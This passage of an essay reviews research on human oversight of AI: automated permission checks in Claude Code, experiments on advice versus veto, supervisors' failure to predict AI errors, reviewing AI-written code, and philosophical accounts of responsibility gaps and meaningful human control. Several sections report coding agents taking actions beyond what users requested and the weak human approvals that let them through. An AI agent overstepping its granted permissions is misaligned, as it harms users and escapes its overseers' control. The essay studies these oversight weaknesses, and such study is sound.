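It also recommends matching permissions to risk, so that agents carry out low-risk actions freely, ask about risky ones and never take certain others, and providing checkpoints from which users can undo an agent's work. Checkpoints relax the time condition, because a user who can restore yesterday's files may have days instead of seconds to act before the damage becomes permanent. They cannot help once a password has reached a stranger. Reviewing actions afterwards also requires records, and only 20%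 of the developers in the study logged or audited what their agents did.

Rules set in advance can spare users many prompts, but people have to be able to write them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studies people without a professional software background who write such rules in plain language. It compares the rules with approval of each action and with automated review, measuring how often the agent completes the required actions, how often each method blocks actions beyond the request, and how much of the user's time each method takes. When the rules do not settle a case, the system can ask the user to approve or reject that one action.

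In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. The check had blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. If it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This arrangement involves decisions at all three levels. Anthropic made a design decision when it changed the default, an administrator who fixes the mode for a company makes a strategic one, and an engineer who returns to manual approval for one task makes a tactical one.

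Kai, an engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, usually runs three or four sessions at once with the automated check on and looks in on them when he needs to. He cannot follow every command across that many sessions. But when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, Kai switches back to interactive mode and goes through each review himself, because that work affects other teams.

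## Experiments on how well people use advice and veto

Kai reads important code reviews himself, which helps only if he catches mistakes that the automated check would miss. The earlier calculations of when a veto helps mostly used invented figures, but researchers have studied how students, military cadets, paid online participants and working programmers handle advice and vetoes.

### Too much trust and too little

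Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For example, a clerk might suspend a payment because the screen displays "high risk", even though the payslips in the file show that the claim is correct. The clerk might also never open a faulty claim because the software did not flag it.

The opposite mistake is to distrust an algorithm and prefer human judgement without good reason, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Tolmeijer and colleagues cite research in which people who saw an AI system make a mistake lost trust in it faster than they did in a human expert. People are also more prone to this distrust if they had wrong expectations of the system, feel they have no control over the decision, or find the output counterintuitive.

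In the veto formula, automation bias lowers r, the share of errors that a reviewer corrects, and unwarranted distrust raises w, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer makes wrong. The same clerk can show both biases, approving hundreds of flags with little scrutiny and then, after one embarrassing mistake, rejecting good ones for a month. Researchers cannot detect either bias from acceptance rates alone. They need cases with known right answers, which experiments on moral dilemmas usually lack.

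### Advice compared with veto

The stadium drone example comes from an experiment in which Tolmeijer and colleagues compared the human in the loop with the human on the loop. They recruited members of the public online and analysed the decisions of 428 people, whose average age was 26. Some played members of an air defence team who had to choose where to bring down the drone. Others played members of a rescue team who had to choose where a drone should deliver gas masks after an explosion at a chemical factory.

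Participants had 30 seconds to choose one of three sites in each decision. In one rescue example, the sites offered an 83% chance of saving 34 people, a 51% chance of saving 87 and a 48% chance of saving 92. The first site gives the best chance of saving anyone, but the second has the highest expected number of survivors, about 44 compared with 28 at the first. Tolmeijer and colleagues wanted dilemmas that divide people, so none of the decisions had a correct answer.

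Every participant made four decisions with a human expert and four with an AI expert, in random order. In one group, the expert gave advice and the participant decided, while in the other, the expert decided and the participant could veto the choice. The human and AI experts made equally good choices. Each followed the probabilities in two decisions and the expected numbers in the other two.

| | Human expert | AI expert |
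|---|---|---|
| Overall trust | 5.11 | 5.36 |
| Trust in the expert's ability | 5.15 | 5.66 |
| Moral trust | 5.00 | 4.46 |
| Expert's responsibility for the harm (1 to 7) | 4.39 | 2.64 |
| Participants who rejected the first choice | 50% | 52% |
| Participants who rejected the second choice | 49% | 55% |
| Participants who rejected the third choice | 46% | 39% |
| Participants who rejected the fourth choice | 43% | 38% |

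Participants thought the AI was more capable but less moral than the human expert, and many thought that moral words did not apply to it. On average, about 121 people marked each moral item, such as "sincere", as unsuitable for the AI, compared with about 45 for the human expert. Participants assigned some of the responsibility to the AI's programmer (3.69) and seller (3.81) instead, and held themselves equally responsible whichever expert they worked with.

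The difference in acceptance appeared only in the third and fourth decisions. Even then, more than a third of participants rejected the AI's choice, which does not look like blind acceptance. Someone who ignored the expert and always went by the expected numbers would have rejected about half of the choices, because half followed the other rule. The early figures are close to what such independent judgement would produce. The later ones suggest that participants relied more on an expert that had made no obvious mistakes.

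Holding a veto rather than receiving advice had no significant effect on participants' trust or acceptance. It also did not change how they assigned responsibility, apart from a small effect on the programmer's share. Tolmeijer and colleagues infer that the level of control matters less than people expect, as long as a human is ultimately responsible.

The experiment is too weak a test to support this. As Tolmeijer and colleagues acknowledge, participants in both groups started from the expert's choice and had to select another site if they disagreed. The instructions also told both groups that they were ultimately responsible. By Baum and Laux's definitions, the two arrangements differ in what happens when the human does not respond. The experiment could not show the effect of this difference because it excluded the 47 people who missed a deadline, about a tenth of those who had passed the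 earlier checks. In a real emergency, these people would have mattered most, because under a veto the expert's choice would have gone ahead when they did not respond.

The finding of "no effect" on acceptance is also less certain than it sounds. The published regression implies that the odds of accepting the expert's choice differed between the groups by a factor of about 1.4, but the data are consistent with anything from practically no difference to a factor of about two.

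A study at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, varied the machine's independence much more. In *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025), 21 people without medical training each played a hospital doctor during a pandemic. The experiment took place in February 2021, when Dutch hospitals feared they would soon have to ration care. In each round, the participant or an AI agent had to send each of 16 fictitious patients to intensive care (three beds), to a ward (six beds), or home.

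Participants first worked alone. They then tried three team designs in random order: the agent advised on each patient, the participant handed some patients over to the agent, or the agent dealt with all patients according to instructions received beforehand. A medical expert had judged which decisions would comply with the ethical guidelines for triage.

Teams complied most often when the participant and agent divided the patients between them, and next most often when the agent advised. When the agent decided alone, compliance was not significantly better than when participants had no help. More simulated patients also survived under the two designs that kept the participant involved, and the most survived when the agent advised, although the health model was not claimed to be medically accurate.

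One reason may be that people looked ahead. Many participants put a severely ill but otherwise fit patient on the ward, against the guidelines, to keep an intensive care bed free for a sicker patient. The agents could not follow such changes of plan. Participants always worked alone first, so practice may explain some of their improvement when they worked in teams, but it cannot explain the differences between the three team designs.

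The participants' sense of control did not differ significantly between the designs, even though they could not influence individual decisions when the agent worked alone. They found that design less engaging and felt less of a moral burden under it. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference in sense of control. Still, a hospital should not treat staff reports of feeling in control of a system as evidence that the staff actually control it.

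### Moral advice from a machine

In an experiment by Tolmeijer and colleagues, participants ended up accepting the AI's choices at least as often as the human's, even though they trusted the AI less on moral matters. A field study with military cadets found a similar gap between what people say about a machine's morals and how they use its advice.

In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), 62 US cadets spent three months of a course working with an assistant on command-and-control exercises. The assistant was a robot with a human-like face for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. The cadets then faced a hypothetical war dilemma with five options, which ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. They first answered on their own. The assistant then recommended minimising total deaths, which in this dilemma meant sacrificing civilians, and they answered again.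 Finally, the assistant recommended minimising civilian deaths, and they answered a third time.

The first recommendation changed the answers of 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser and 10 of the 21 with a human adviser. Of these 30 cadets, 28 changed their answer again after the opposite recommendation, and 16 ended with their original answer. Some cadets in the robot group wrote that they rejected the robot's moral authority, including one who wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer". But the robot group as a whole changed their answers about as often as the group with a human adviser.

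The human adviser had the same effect, so the study does not show a bias towards machines in particular. The groups were also so small that a true difference of 20 percentage points could have gone undetected. No cadets answered three times without advice, so some may have reconsidered because the question was repeated. But random changes of mind would not explain why everyone who changed their answer after the second recommendation moved towards protecting civilians.

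For a military commander, it is more worrying that the answers moved so easily in both directions. About half of the cadets changed their minds about who should die when the adviser gave them a different priority but no new facts. Whoever writes such a system's recommendations would strongly influence decisions that officers still make and sign themselves.

### Seeing an error coming

A supervisor with a veto often has to recognise that something will go wrong before it does. Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) tested this ability in *Human control redressed*, using a computer game in which a player lands a spaceship between two flags. Unlike the moral dilemmas, the game had clear right and wrong answers.

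The 119 participants, all students at Swiss universities, first played 30 rounds themselves. They then watched between half and three quarters of each of 40 recorded landings, 20 by an AI and 20 by a human, and predicted whether the ship would land safely. The experimenters drew one landing by each pilot and paid eight Swiss francs for each of the two that the participant had predicted correctly. Participants could earn another two francs for each pilot by estimating their own score to within one landing. On average they earned 30 francs for about an hour.

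Participants correctly predicted 68% of the human's landings but only 58% of the AI's, according to pooled figures from Christen and colleagues. They also took longer to predict the AI's landings. A similar gap appeared in the half of the sessions that did not reveal which pilot was flying, so the cause was probably how the AI flew rather than prejudice against it. Human players usually steadied the ship above the landing pad and then came down. The AI, which had learned by trial and error, tended to leave the area between the flags, land outside it and slide along the ground to the centre.

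A score of 58% is slightly worse than a student would have achieved by predicting success every time, because 60% of the recorded landings were successful. Suppose that the students who knew which pilot was flying had vetoed every landing they expected to fail, and that each veto had reversed the outcome. The human pilot's failure rate would have fallen from 40% to about 32%, while the AI's would have risen from 40% to about 41%.

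Participants did not notice this. They gave nearly the same estimate for both pilots when Kandul and colleagues asked how many predictions they had got right. An organisation that relied on such supervisors' own reports would see no reason to give them more help with the AI.

Participants received no feedback on their predictions, so the experiment shows how people judge an unfamiliar system, and its results may not apply to a supervisor who has worked with one for a year. Someone who had seen the AI slide safely to the centre fifty times might stop mistaking the manoeuvre for a crash. The gap should also be smaller for an AI that solves a task much as people do. But developers often use AI because it finds solutions that people would not, and supervision will probably be harder in those cases.

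### Comparing the pair with the better partner

A person supervising an AI can do better than they would alone and still do no better than the AI would alone. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier results, of 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the pair did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When people alone did better than the AI, combining the two tended to improve on their results, but when the AI alone did better, adding a person tended to make its results worse.

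Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has improved a great deal since. If the pattern still holds, losses should now be more common, because the AI is the stronger partner in many more tasks. This agrees with the earlier veto calculation, in which the same reviewer who improved a poor system's results made a good system's results worse.

Designers often hope explanations will help people see when to overrule the machine. An explanation might list the facts that counted most towards a flag, describe what would have to change for the flag to disappear, or show similar past claims. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of such explanations in tasks where people chose between fixed answers.

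People who received AI predictions with explanations did better than people without any support, by 0.52 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average supported person did better than about 70% of the unsupported people. Most of this gain seems to come from the predictions. People who received explanations did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who saw the same kind of AI advice without them, which puts their average above about 54% of the group without explanations.

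Even this small benefit is doubtful. Haag rated how likely each study's methods were to distort its result. The lowest-risk studies showed a benefit of 0.05, which was not statistically significant, while the high-risk studies showed 0.28. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate falls to 0.07 and is compatible with no effect. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

Haag did not compare the pairs with AI working alone, so the figure of 0.52 does not show that the people contributed anything. Staff could achieve the same improvement by simply following good predictions. Explanations can still be useful even when they don't help the clerk, because a family that loses its benefits needs to know why in order to appeal.

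Individual studies vary widely, and Haag suggests that an explanation may help only when its form suits the task. *Uncovering the dynamics of human-AI hybrid performance* (Göndöcs, Horváth and Dörfler, 2025) draws on studies published between 2018 and 2024 to identify 24 factors that affect how well people and AI work together, and describes many of their effects as interdependent. A model with 24 interacting factors can explain almost any result afterwards, even though the effects may well be interdependent. An employer can therefore use the factors as a checklist of things to examine, but not to predict how staff will perform.

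### How far the laboratory results carry over

None of the four experiments above tested a current general-purpose model, and in none of them could a decision harm anybody.

| Study | Participants | AI | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolmeijer and colleagues | 428 members of the public | Choices prepared by the researchers | Fictional lives |
| Van den Bosch and colleagues | 21 people without medical training | An algorithm that applied triage rules | Simulated patients |
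| *Robots in the moral loop* | 62 cadets | A robot with prepared moral advice | A hypothetical war |
| Kandul and colleagues | 119 students | A neural network trained on one game | A few Swiss francs |

Using lay participants may overstate how persuasive the machine would be to professionals. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that lay people are more likely than experts to prefer an algorithm's advice. An experienced air defence officer might therefore reject more of the AI's choices, which may or may not improve the outcomes.

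Errors were also unusually common in the laboratory, where forty per cent of the recorded landings failed, so the students had good reason to watch each one closely. A clerk whose software is wrong once in a hundred claims may find no errors all morning and stop looking. Kandul and colleagues accept that supervisors of an accurate system would shift their attention towards detecting mistakes, but their experiment did not test how well people detect mistakes that are rare.

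Unlike the laboratory systems, current models can also argue for their answers in fluent prose and reply to objections. The cadets changed their answers after a short written recommendation. A longer argument might have been easier to resist, since it would have given them more to examine, or it might have been more convincing. These experiments do not show which.

### Reviewing the work of AI agents

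Programming provides evidence from real work with recent systems, because companies record who proposed and who reviewed each change to their software. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of accepted pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

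Output per active developer roughly doubled, from 21 pull requests a month to 44. By the end, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-written. The company received 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
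| With human approval but no comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| With an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The amount of human review increased even though the percentage of pull requests receiving it fell. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026, and the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65. The number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention to give, and most of the extra code did not receive it.

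A silent approval does not prove that the reviewer failed to read the code, since good code may need no comment. The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, and so did later fixes. The automated reviewers may have been good enough, or the AI's code may have needed less correction. But a company reverses a change only after somebody notices a problem, so the reversal rate may miss faults that take years to appear. He and colleagues studied a single company that was unusually keen on AI, and they describe how review changed but do not claim to have isolated the cause.

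Users of coding agents approve 97% of permission prompts, but they seem far more critical of the agents' work than that figure suggests. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, reports that users interrupted Claude Code in between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns and objected to or corrected its work after about 46% of their prompts. Most of their supervision therefore happens once they can see a result, rather than when the agent asks permission to act. Users can still fix a misplaced button at that point, but it is too late to stop the agent from deleting a database.

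Users objected about equally often whether they wrote some of the code themselves or left all of it to the agent. But code left entirely to the agent introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per thousand lines as code written by people alone. The extra vulnerabilities likely didn't lead to many more objections because users object to problems they can see, such as crashes, and a program with a security hole usually runs normally.

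*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* measured how often people approved actions that went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to review every action approved 40% of the excessive ones they saw. With an automated reviewer in place, participants approved 46% of the excessive actions that still reached them. Participants who had written their own rules beforehand approved 67% of the excessive actions that the rules left for them to decide.

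The last figure is surprising, because people who have just written rules might be expected to be more alert. Perhaps they assumed that their rules had already caught anything dangerous. The difference remained after the analysis adjusted for which actions each group saw, and adjusting for preferences that participants stated before the task hardly changed the comparison with the automated reviewer. The rules did not make up for the difference. Among the first 94 participants, those with their own rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those whose approval was needed for every action.

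Better approvals also take effort. Most developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* found it demanding to supervise agents, even when their workload had fallen. The study proposes, as a hypothesis for others to test, that this strain leads developers to approve code they do not fully understand. It recommends that managers count supervision as work and allow time for it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the target counted only accepted pull requests, so finding faults in a colleague's code did not help reviewers meet their own targets.

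### Training and the order of decisions

Being good at a task may not make someone good at supervising a machine that does it. In the spaceship experiment, students who landed more often were more confident but no better at predicting either pilot's landings. Students with a landing rate ten percentage points higher estimated their own score about two points higher.

This is weak evidence against training. Most of the students never landed successfully, so the experiment only compared beginners who differed slightly in skill. They had also practised landing rather than predicting. A fairer test would show supervisors hundreds of the AI's attempts and tell them each time what happened next. Tolmeijer and colleagues cite a study of a different kind of training, which found that people over-relied on a machine learning model less often once they understood how its performance depends on the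 task. For the benefits authority, that would mean teaching clerks how to assess a claim and also which claims the software handles badly, such as those from self-employed people with irregular income.

On-screen warnings are a poor substitute. *Let the Agent Do It?* reviews research on browser warnings, which shows that their presentation affects how people respond but that repeated exposure can reduce attention. A clerk may heed a message to check carefully at first, then stop noticing it within days.

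Another possible remedy is to have people commit to a judgement before they see the machine's. Some of the experiments that Green reviewed found better results this way. The cadets recorded their own answers first, and about half still changed them after the advice. No cadets received the advice first, so nobody knows whether even more of them would have followed it in that case. The procedure also takes time, which a drone operator with 30 seconds may not have.

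Where there is time, recording the first judgement also lets an employer measure both kinds of bias. Suppose a clerk assesses 200 old claims whose correct outcomes the authority knows, then sees the software's answers and may change his or her own. The clerk and the software initially disagree on 40 claims; the software is right on 25 and the clerk on 15. The clerk switches to the software's answer in 15 of the 25 claims where it is right, and in 6 of the 15 where it is wrong.

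On these 40 claims, the clerk would have made 25 errors alone and makes 16 with the software's advice. Ten of those come from rejecting good advice and six from accepting bad advice. The software alone would have made 15.

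## Who is responsible when several levels contribute

The clerk who made 16 errors on 40 disputed claims signed all 40 files. The provider that trained the software and the managers who bought it contributed to the errors, but their names do not appear in the files. If a family loses its home over one of these claims, some philosophers think there may be a responsibility gap, meaning that it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible for the harm.

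### Sparrow's argument

The best-known version of the argument concerns weapons. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. The machine knows that they want to surrender and kills them for a reason, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge.

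1. An army can fight justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong targets. Even if they gave no warning, a machine that learns can make choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commanding officer ordered the weapon's use, but if the machine really chooses its own targets, that order does not determine whom it kills.
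4. The machine is not responsible, because only something that people can punish can be responsible, and only something that can suffer can be punished.
5. There are no other candidates.

So nobody is responsible, and it is wrong to use such weapons. Sparrow bases the first premise on respect for the enemy, arguing that an army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin". Sparrow accepts that some accidental deaths for which nobody is to blame are regrettable but inevitable in every war, but objects to weapons that would make such deaths typical.

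The list leaves out the operator because this aircraft has none. Sparrow thinks requiring human approval of each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but expects armed forces to stop requiring it as combat speeds up and enemies jam the radio links. A version of the problem also arises with a human in charge. Fighter pilots may rely on an AI system to mark other aircraft as friend or foe, and Sparrow asks whether a pilot is still responsible if the marking is wrong.

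The argument that responsibility requires both control and knowledge applies at all three levels. The designer cannot foresee the particular case, the commander does not control the choice of target, and the operator controls the final step but does not know what produced the information on the display.

### What each person could control and know

In the stadium example, an engineer, a city official and an operator all contributed to the deaths of the children in the park.

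| | Could have changed | Could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | The data behind the crash zones | That population figures miss gatherings |
| City official | Where the system may bring drones down, and how much time operators have | That the system has no information about events |
| Operator | The crash site for this drone | Who was in the park, if there was time to look |

None of them knew the children were there, but the engineer and the official knew enough, or could have found out enough, to take a precaution. To be negligent, a person only has to ignore a foreseeable kind of harm. If someone lets an aggressive dog run loose near a school and it bites a child, the owner is to blame even if they didn't know which child it would attack.

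Sparrow accepts that people can be responsible for negligence, and compares weapons that are merely unpredictable to artillery, whose users are responsible for stray shells. On his account, a responsibility gap arises only when the machine's choices are its own in some stronger sense, because nobody else can be responsible for what an autonomous agent does. This seems too strong, since a person who pays for a murder is guilty of it even though the hired killer acts autonomously.

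Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but too immature to bear responsibility. The comparison is good, but it seems to support the opposite conclusion. If an officer hands a child a rifle, most people would blame the officer more severely because the child cannot be held responsible for what happens next.

Part of the argument survives, because although the officer who sent the aircraft may have been reckless, no human decided to kill men who were surrendering. If a human pilot had done it, a court could try the pilot for the killing as well as the officer for recklessness. Anyone who thinks the dead soldiers' families deserve a culprit for the killing itself will still see a gap in responsibility. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) summarises the view of the philosopher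 Daniel Tigard, who would reply that the demand for a culprit is misplaced if neither the machine nor any human is a fitting target for blame.

The argument also examines the candidates one at a time, as if only one person could be responsible. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, instead looks for responsibility in the military chain of command. The Modern War Institute's article likewise discusses the control that developers and campaign planners exercise long before any strike. If three people could each have prevented a death and each carelessly failed to, all three may be fully to blame. If they instead divided a fixed amount of blame, an organisation could reduce each person's guilt by adding staff.

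If everyone acted reasonably, sharing responsibility among them does not make anyone blameworthy. If the engineer had tested event data and found it unreliable, the official had relied on sound trials, and the operator had used every available second, the deaths would be an accident, as they might be with a human pilot. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose filling such gaps with a "blank check", in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever the machine does. The families would then have someone to confront, and a general who had accepted responsibility would have a strong motive to test the weapon. But accepting blame does not make a person blameworthy, just as a mother who offers to go to prison for her son has not committed his crime.

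### Tracking and tracing

Another approach is to work out what kind of control keeps people responsible and require it before anyone uses the system. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) builds on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of how people control their own actions. In this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A phobia can prevent someone from responding to reasons, and a brainwashed person acts on a process that belongs to someone else. The paper treats an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act, and derives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

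The first is tracking. The system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. This is a claim about what the system would do if things were different. For the drone defence it would include two conditionals:

- If the park were empty, the system would choose the park.
- If children were in the park, the system would choose another site or alert the operator.

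The system in the example satisfies only the first. A good record does not establish tracking, because a system can succeed for the wrong reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs by detecting snow in the background. It did well because most of the wolves stood in snow, but it would have labeled a husky in snow a wolf.

The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who helped design or use the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and how it may affect the world. That person must also understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. They need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to steer safely when the accident happens, but is responsible because they decided earlier to drink and drive.

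A system can satisfy both conditions without an operator. Suppose the drone defence acts alone, but only over a reservoir closed to the public, and holds fire if its sensors detect a boat or a swimmer. The city's head of security has watched the trials, knows how often the sensors miss a swimmer and expects to answer for any death. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if it has a lane to itself.

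Now suppose the system operates over the city and an operator has to approve every interception. The screen shows one recommended site and a button. The system would recommend the park with or without children in it, so it fails the tracking condition. The operator has had an hour's training and assumes the provider is responsible for the choice of sites. The engineers know the population figures don't account for gatherings, but think the city should deal with this. The official in charge accepts responsibility but believes the system can detect crowds. So nobody satisfies the tracing condition, even though a human is in the loop.

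Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Tracing fails because no single person has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility. They call this a responsibility gap, but the engineers could have warned the official and the official could have asked, so both look negligent. The two conditions are therefore more useful for finding faults before a system goes into use than for deciding afterwards whether anyone is to blame.

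They also imply duties at each level. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, users must check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers must make that check possible. They doubt that military commanders can now make this check. A commander would have to judge, among other things, how accurate the weapon is, whether civilians are near, whether the enemy could tamper with its software and whether staff could switch it off in time.

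### What the control is for

The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons count, so they may be those of designers, users or lawmakers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful human control over it, because the weapon does what the commander wants. Control in their sense makes the commander culpable, but it does not make the attack less wrong.

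Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, objects to how some campaigners use the phrase "meaningful human control". Article 36, the group that introduced it, and Human Rights Watch want humans to control each individual attack. No weapon that selects and engages targets by itself could meet this demand, so Wood calls the demand a ban in disguise. It would also rule out anti-missile systems that armed forces have used for decades.

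Wood also rejects tracking as a requirement, using the example of an office thermostat. Suppose a visitor has a medical condition that makes a cold room dangerous. The thermostat cannot respond to this reason for turning up the heat, but the person who set it still controls it and has forgotten about the visitor. Similarly, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun and is using it criminally.

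Wood argues that people can control a weapon through the limits they set before launching it. If an anti-tank weapon cannot tell a tank from a tractor, its users can keep it away from farmland or launch it at night, when the farmers are at home but the tanks are still in the field. Used this way, the weapon extends its users' will even though nobody can recall it.

The thermostat example shows that people can be responsible for a machine that ignores an important moral reason. This suggests that the tracing condition keeps someone responsible, while the tracking condition mostly makes harm less likely. Wood's alternative is also limited, because it assumes that users act in good faith and excludes systems that continue to learn after launch. Sparrow was worried about those learning systems, so Wood's argument does not resolve the hardest form of the original problem.

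Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, traces much of the confusion to people who demand control without explaining why they want it. Davidovic identifies five purposes, and each may require a different person to have control.

| Purpose | Who should have control |
|---|---|
| Safety and precision | Whoever can prevent the most harm, according to tests |
| Responsibility and accountability | Almost anyone, if the assignment is clear and the person understands enough |
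| Morality and dignity | A human who makes the final decision to kill |
| Democratic engagement and consent | People affected by the system, who need to understand and challenge it |
| Institutional stability | Whoever makes the public trust the system, even if the control is only apparent |

The purposes of human control, such as safety and dignity, can conflict. If tests showed that operators made the drone defence less accurate, that would be a safety reason not to have an operator, though dignity might still require one. If a city asks for "meaningful human control" without saying which purpose takes priority, it leaves that choice to its supplier.

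The last purpose is the most troubling. Davidovic gives the example of a backup driver who reassures pedestrians without making a self-driving car any safer, but does not say whether this would be a good reason to employ one. If the car hit somebody, the driver would be the obvious person to blame.

### Blame that operators absorb

In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona with her bicycle. The software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. Uber's system had also disabled the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Police said the driver had been streaming a television show. Prosecutors did not charge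 Uber, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses this case to illustrate a wider pattern. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation. The operator may still be at fault. The Uber driver plainly was, but so were the people who disabled the brakes and relied on one bored person to replace them.

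At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. They had no direct reading of the cooling water in a crucial tank, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, but newspapers blamed human error.

Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it. At one point the nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. The warning started again each time a pilot began to correct the mistake. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but those on this aircraft had not yet been replaced.

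Elish finds part of the explanation in how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed, so the people who wrote the rule assigned the blame to the pilot years before the flight.

Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have seen the malfunction. She also notes that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators may therefore be most likely to be blamed when the news breaks quickly and they appear to have had a chance to act. We cannot tell from a few well-known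 accidents how common this pattern is.

Christen and colleagues warn that people who keep the final decision risk becoming "moral scapegoats" for the AI's mistakes, and that this could be the "moral price" of better decisions overall. They suggest reversing the roles of human and AI to avoid this. An organisation could also take more of the blame itself, for instance by promising in advance to defend operators who followed its procedures.

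One way to judge whether an operator deserves blame is to ask whether another competent person would probably have made the same mistake. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, more than six in seven people failed to refuse the dangerous command. A company that sacked one engineer for the same mistake would be punishing something that most people do under those conditions. This comparison does not settle the question, because most drivers sometimes speed and are still at fault when they do.

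### How people assign responsibility

*In the loop, out of sync* reports two online experiments from 2026 on how the public assigns blame. Participants read about a hospital where an AI triage system wrongly gave a patient low priority and the patient died. They rated the moral responsibility of the AI system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it. The nurse, IT staff and board correspond to the tactical, design and strategic levels.

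In the first experiment, 260 people each read a version in which the nurse was in, on or out of the loop. Ratings of the nurse, the IT staff and the board barely differed between the in-the-loop and on-the-loop versions. Taking the nurse out of the loop changed all three ratings, by at least 1.39 standard deviations for the nurse and at least 0.73 for the others. The AI's rating stayed the same. Tolmeijer and colleagues similarly found that people assigned responsibility in much the same way under a veto and an advisory arrangement.

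The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system satisfied tracking and tracing. When it did not, participants blamed the IT staff and the board more. The paper calls this effect pronounced, but it accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the ratings of the IT staff and 3% for the board. The nurse's rating did not change significantly, so participants did not excuse the nurse for having to work with a bad system that others had built or commissioned. Elish's account would predict this, although the experiment used a short story about a fictional hospital, without the publicity and lawyers that a real case can involve.

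Operators may also blame themselves too readily. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather or a broken camera. In each situation, participants had seven seconds to choose from six actions or reject them all. An AI system greyed out actions it considered unsafe, leaving some participants with all six in every situation and others with four, two or one. The AI never greyed out the right action, but in the last situation every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how strongly they agreed with statements about responsibility on a seven-point scale.

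Participants with one action felt less responsible than everyone else. They also felt they had known less and contributed less to the crash. Those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six. Ratings of the developer did not differ between the groups. Ratings of the AI differed only between the groups with one and six actions, a difference the paper's summary leaves out.

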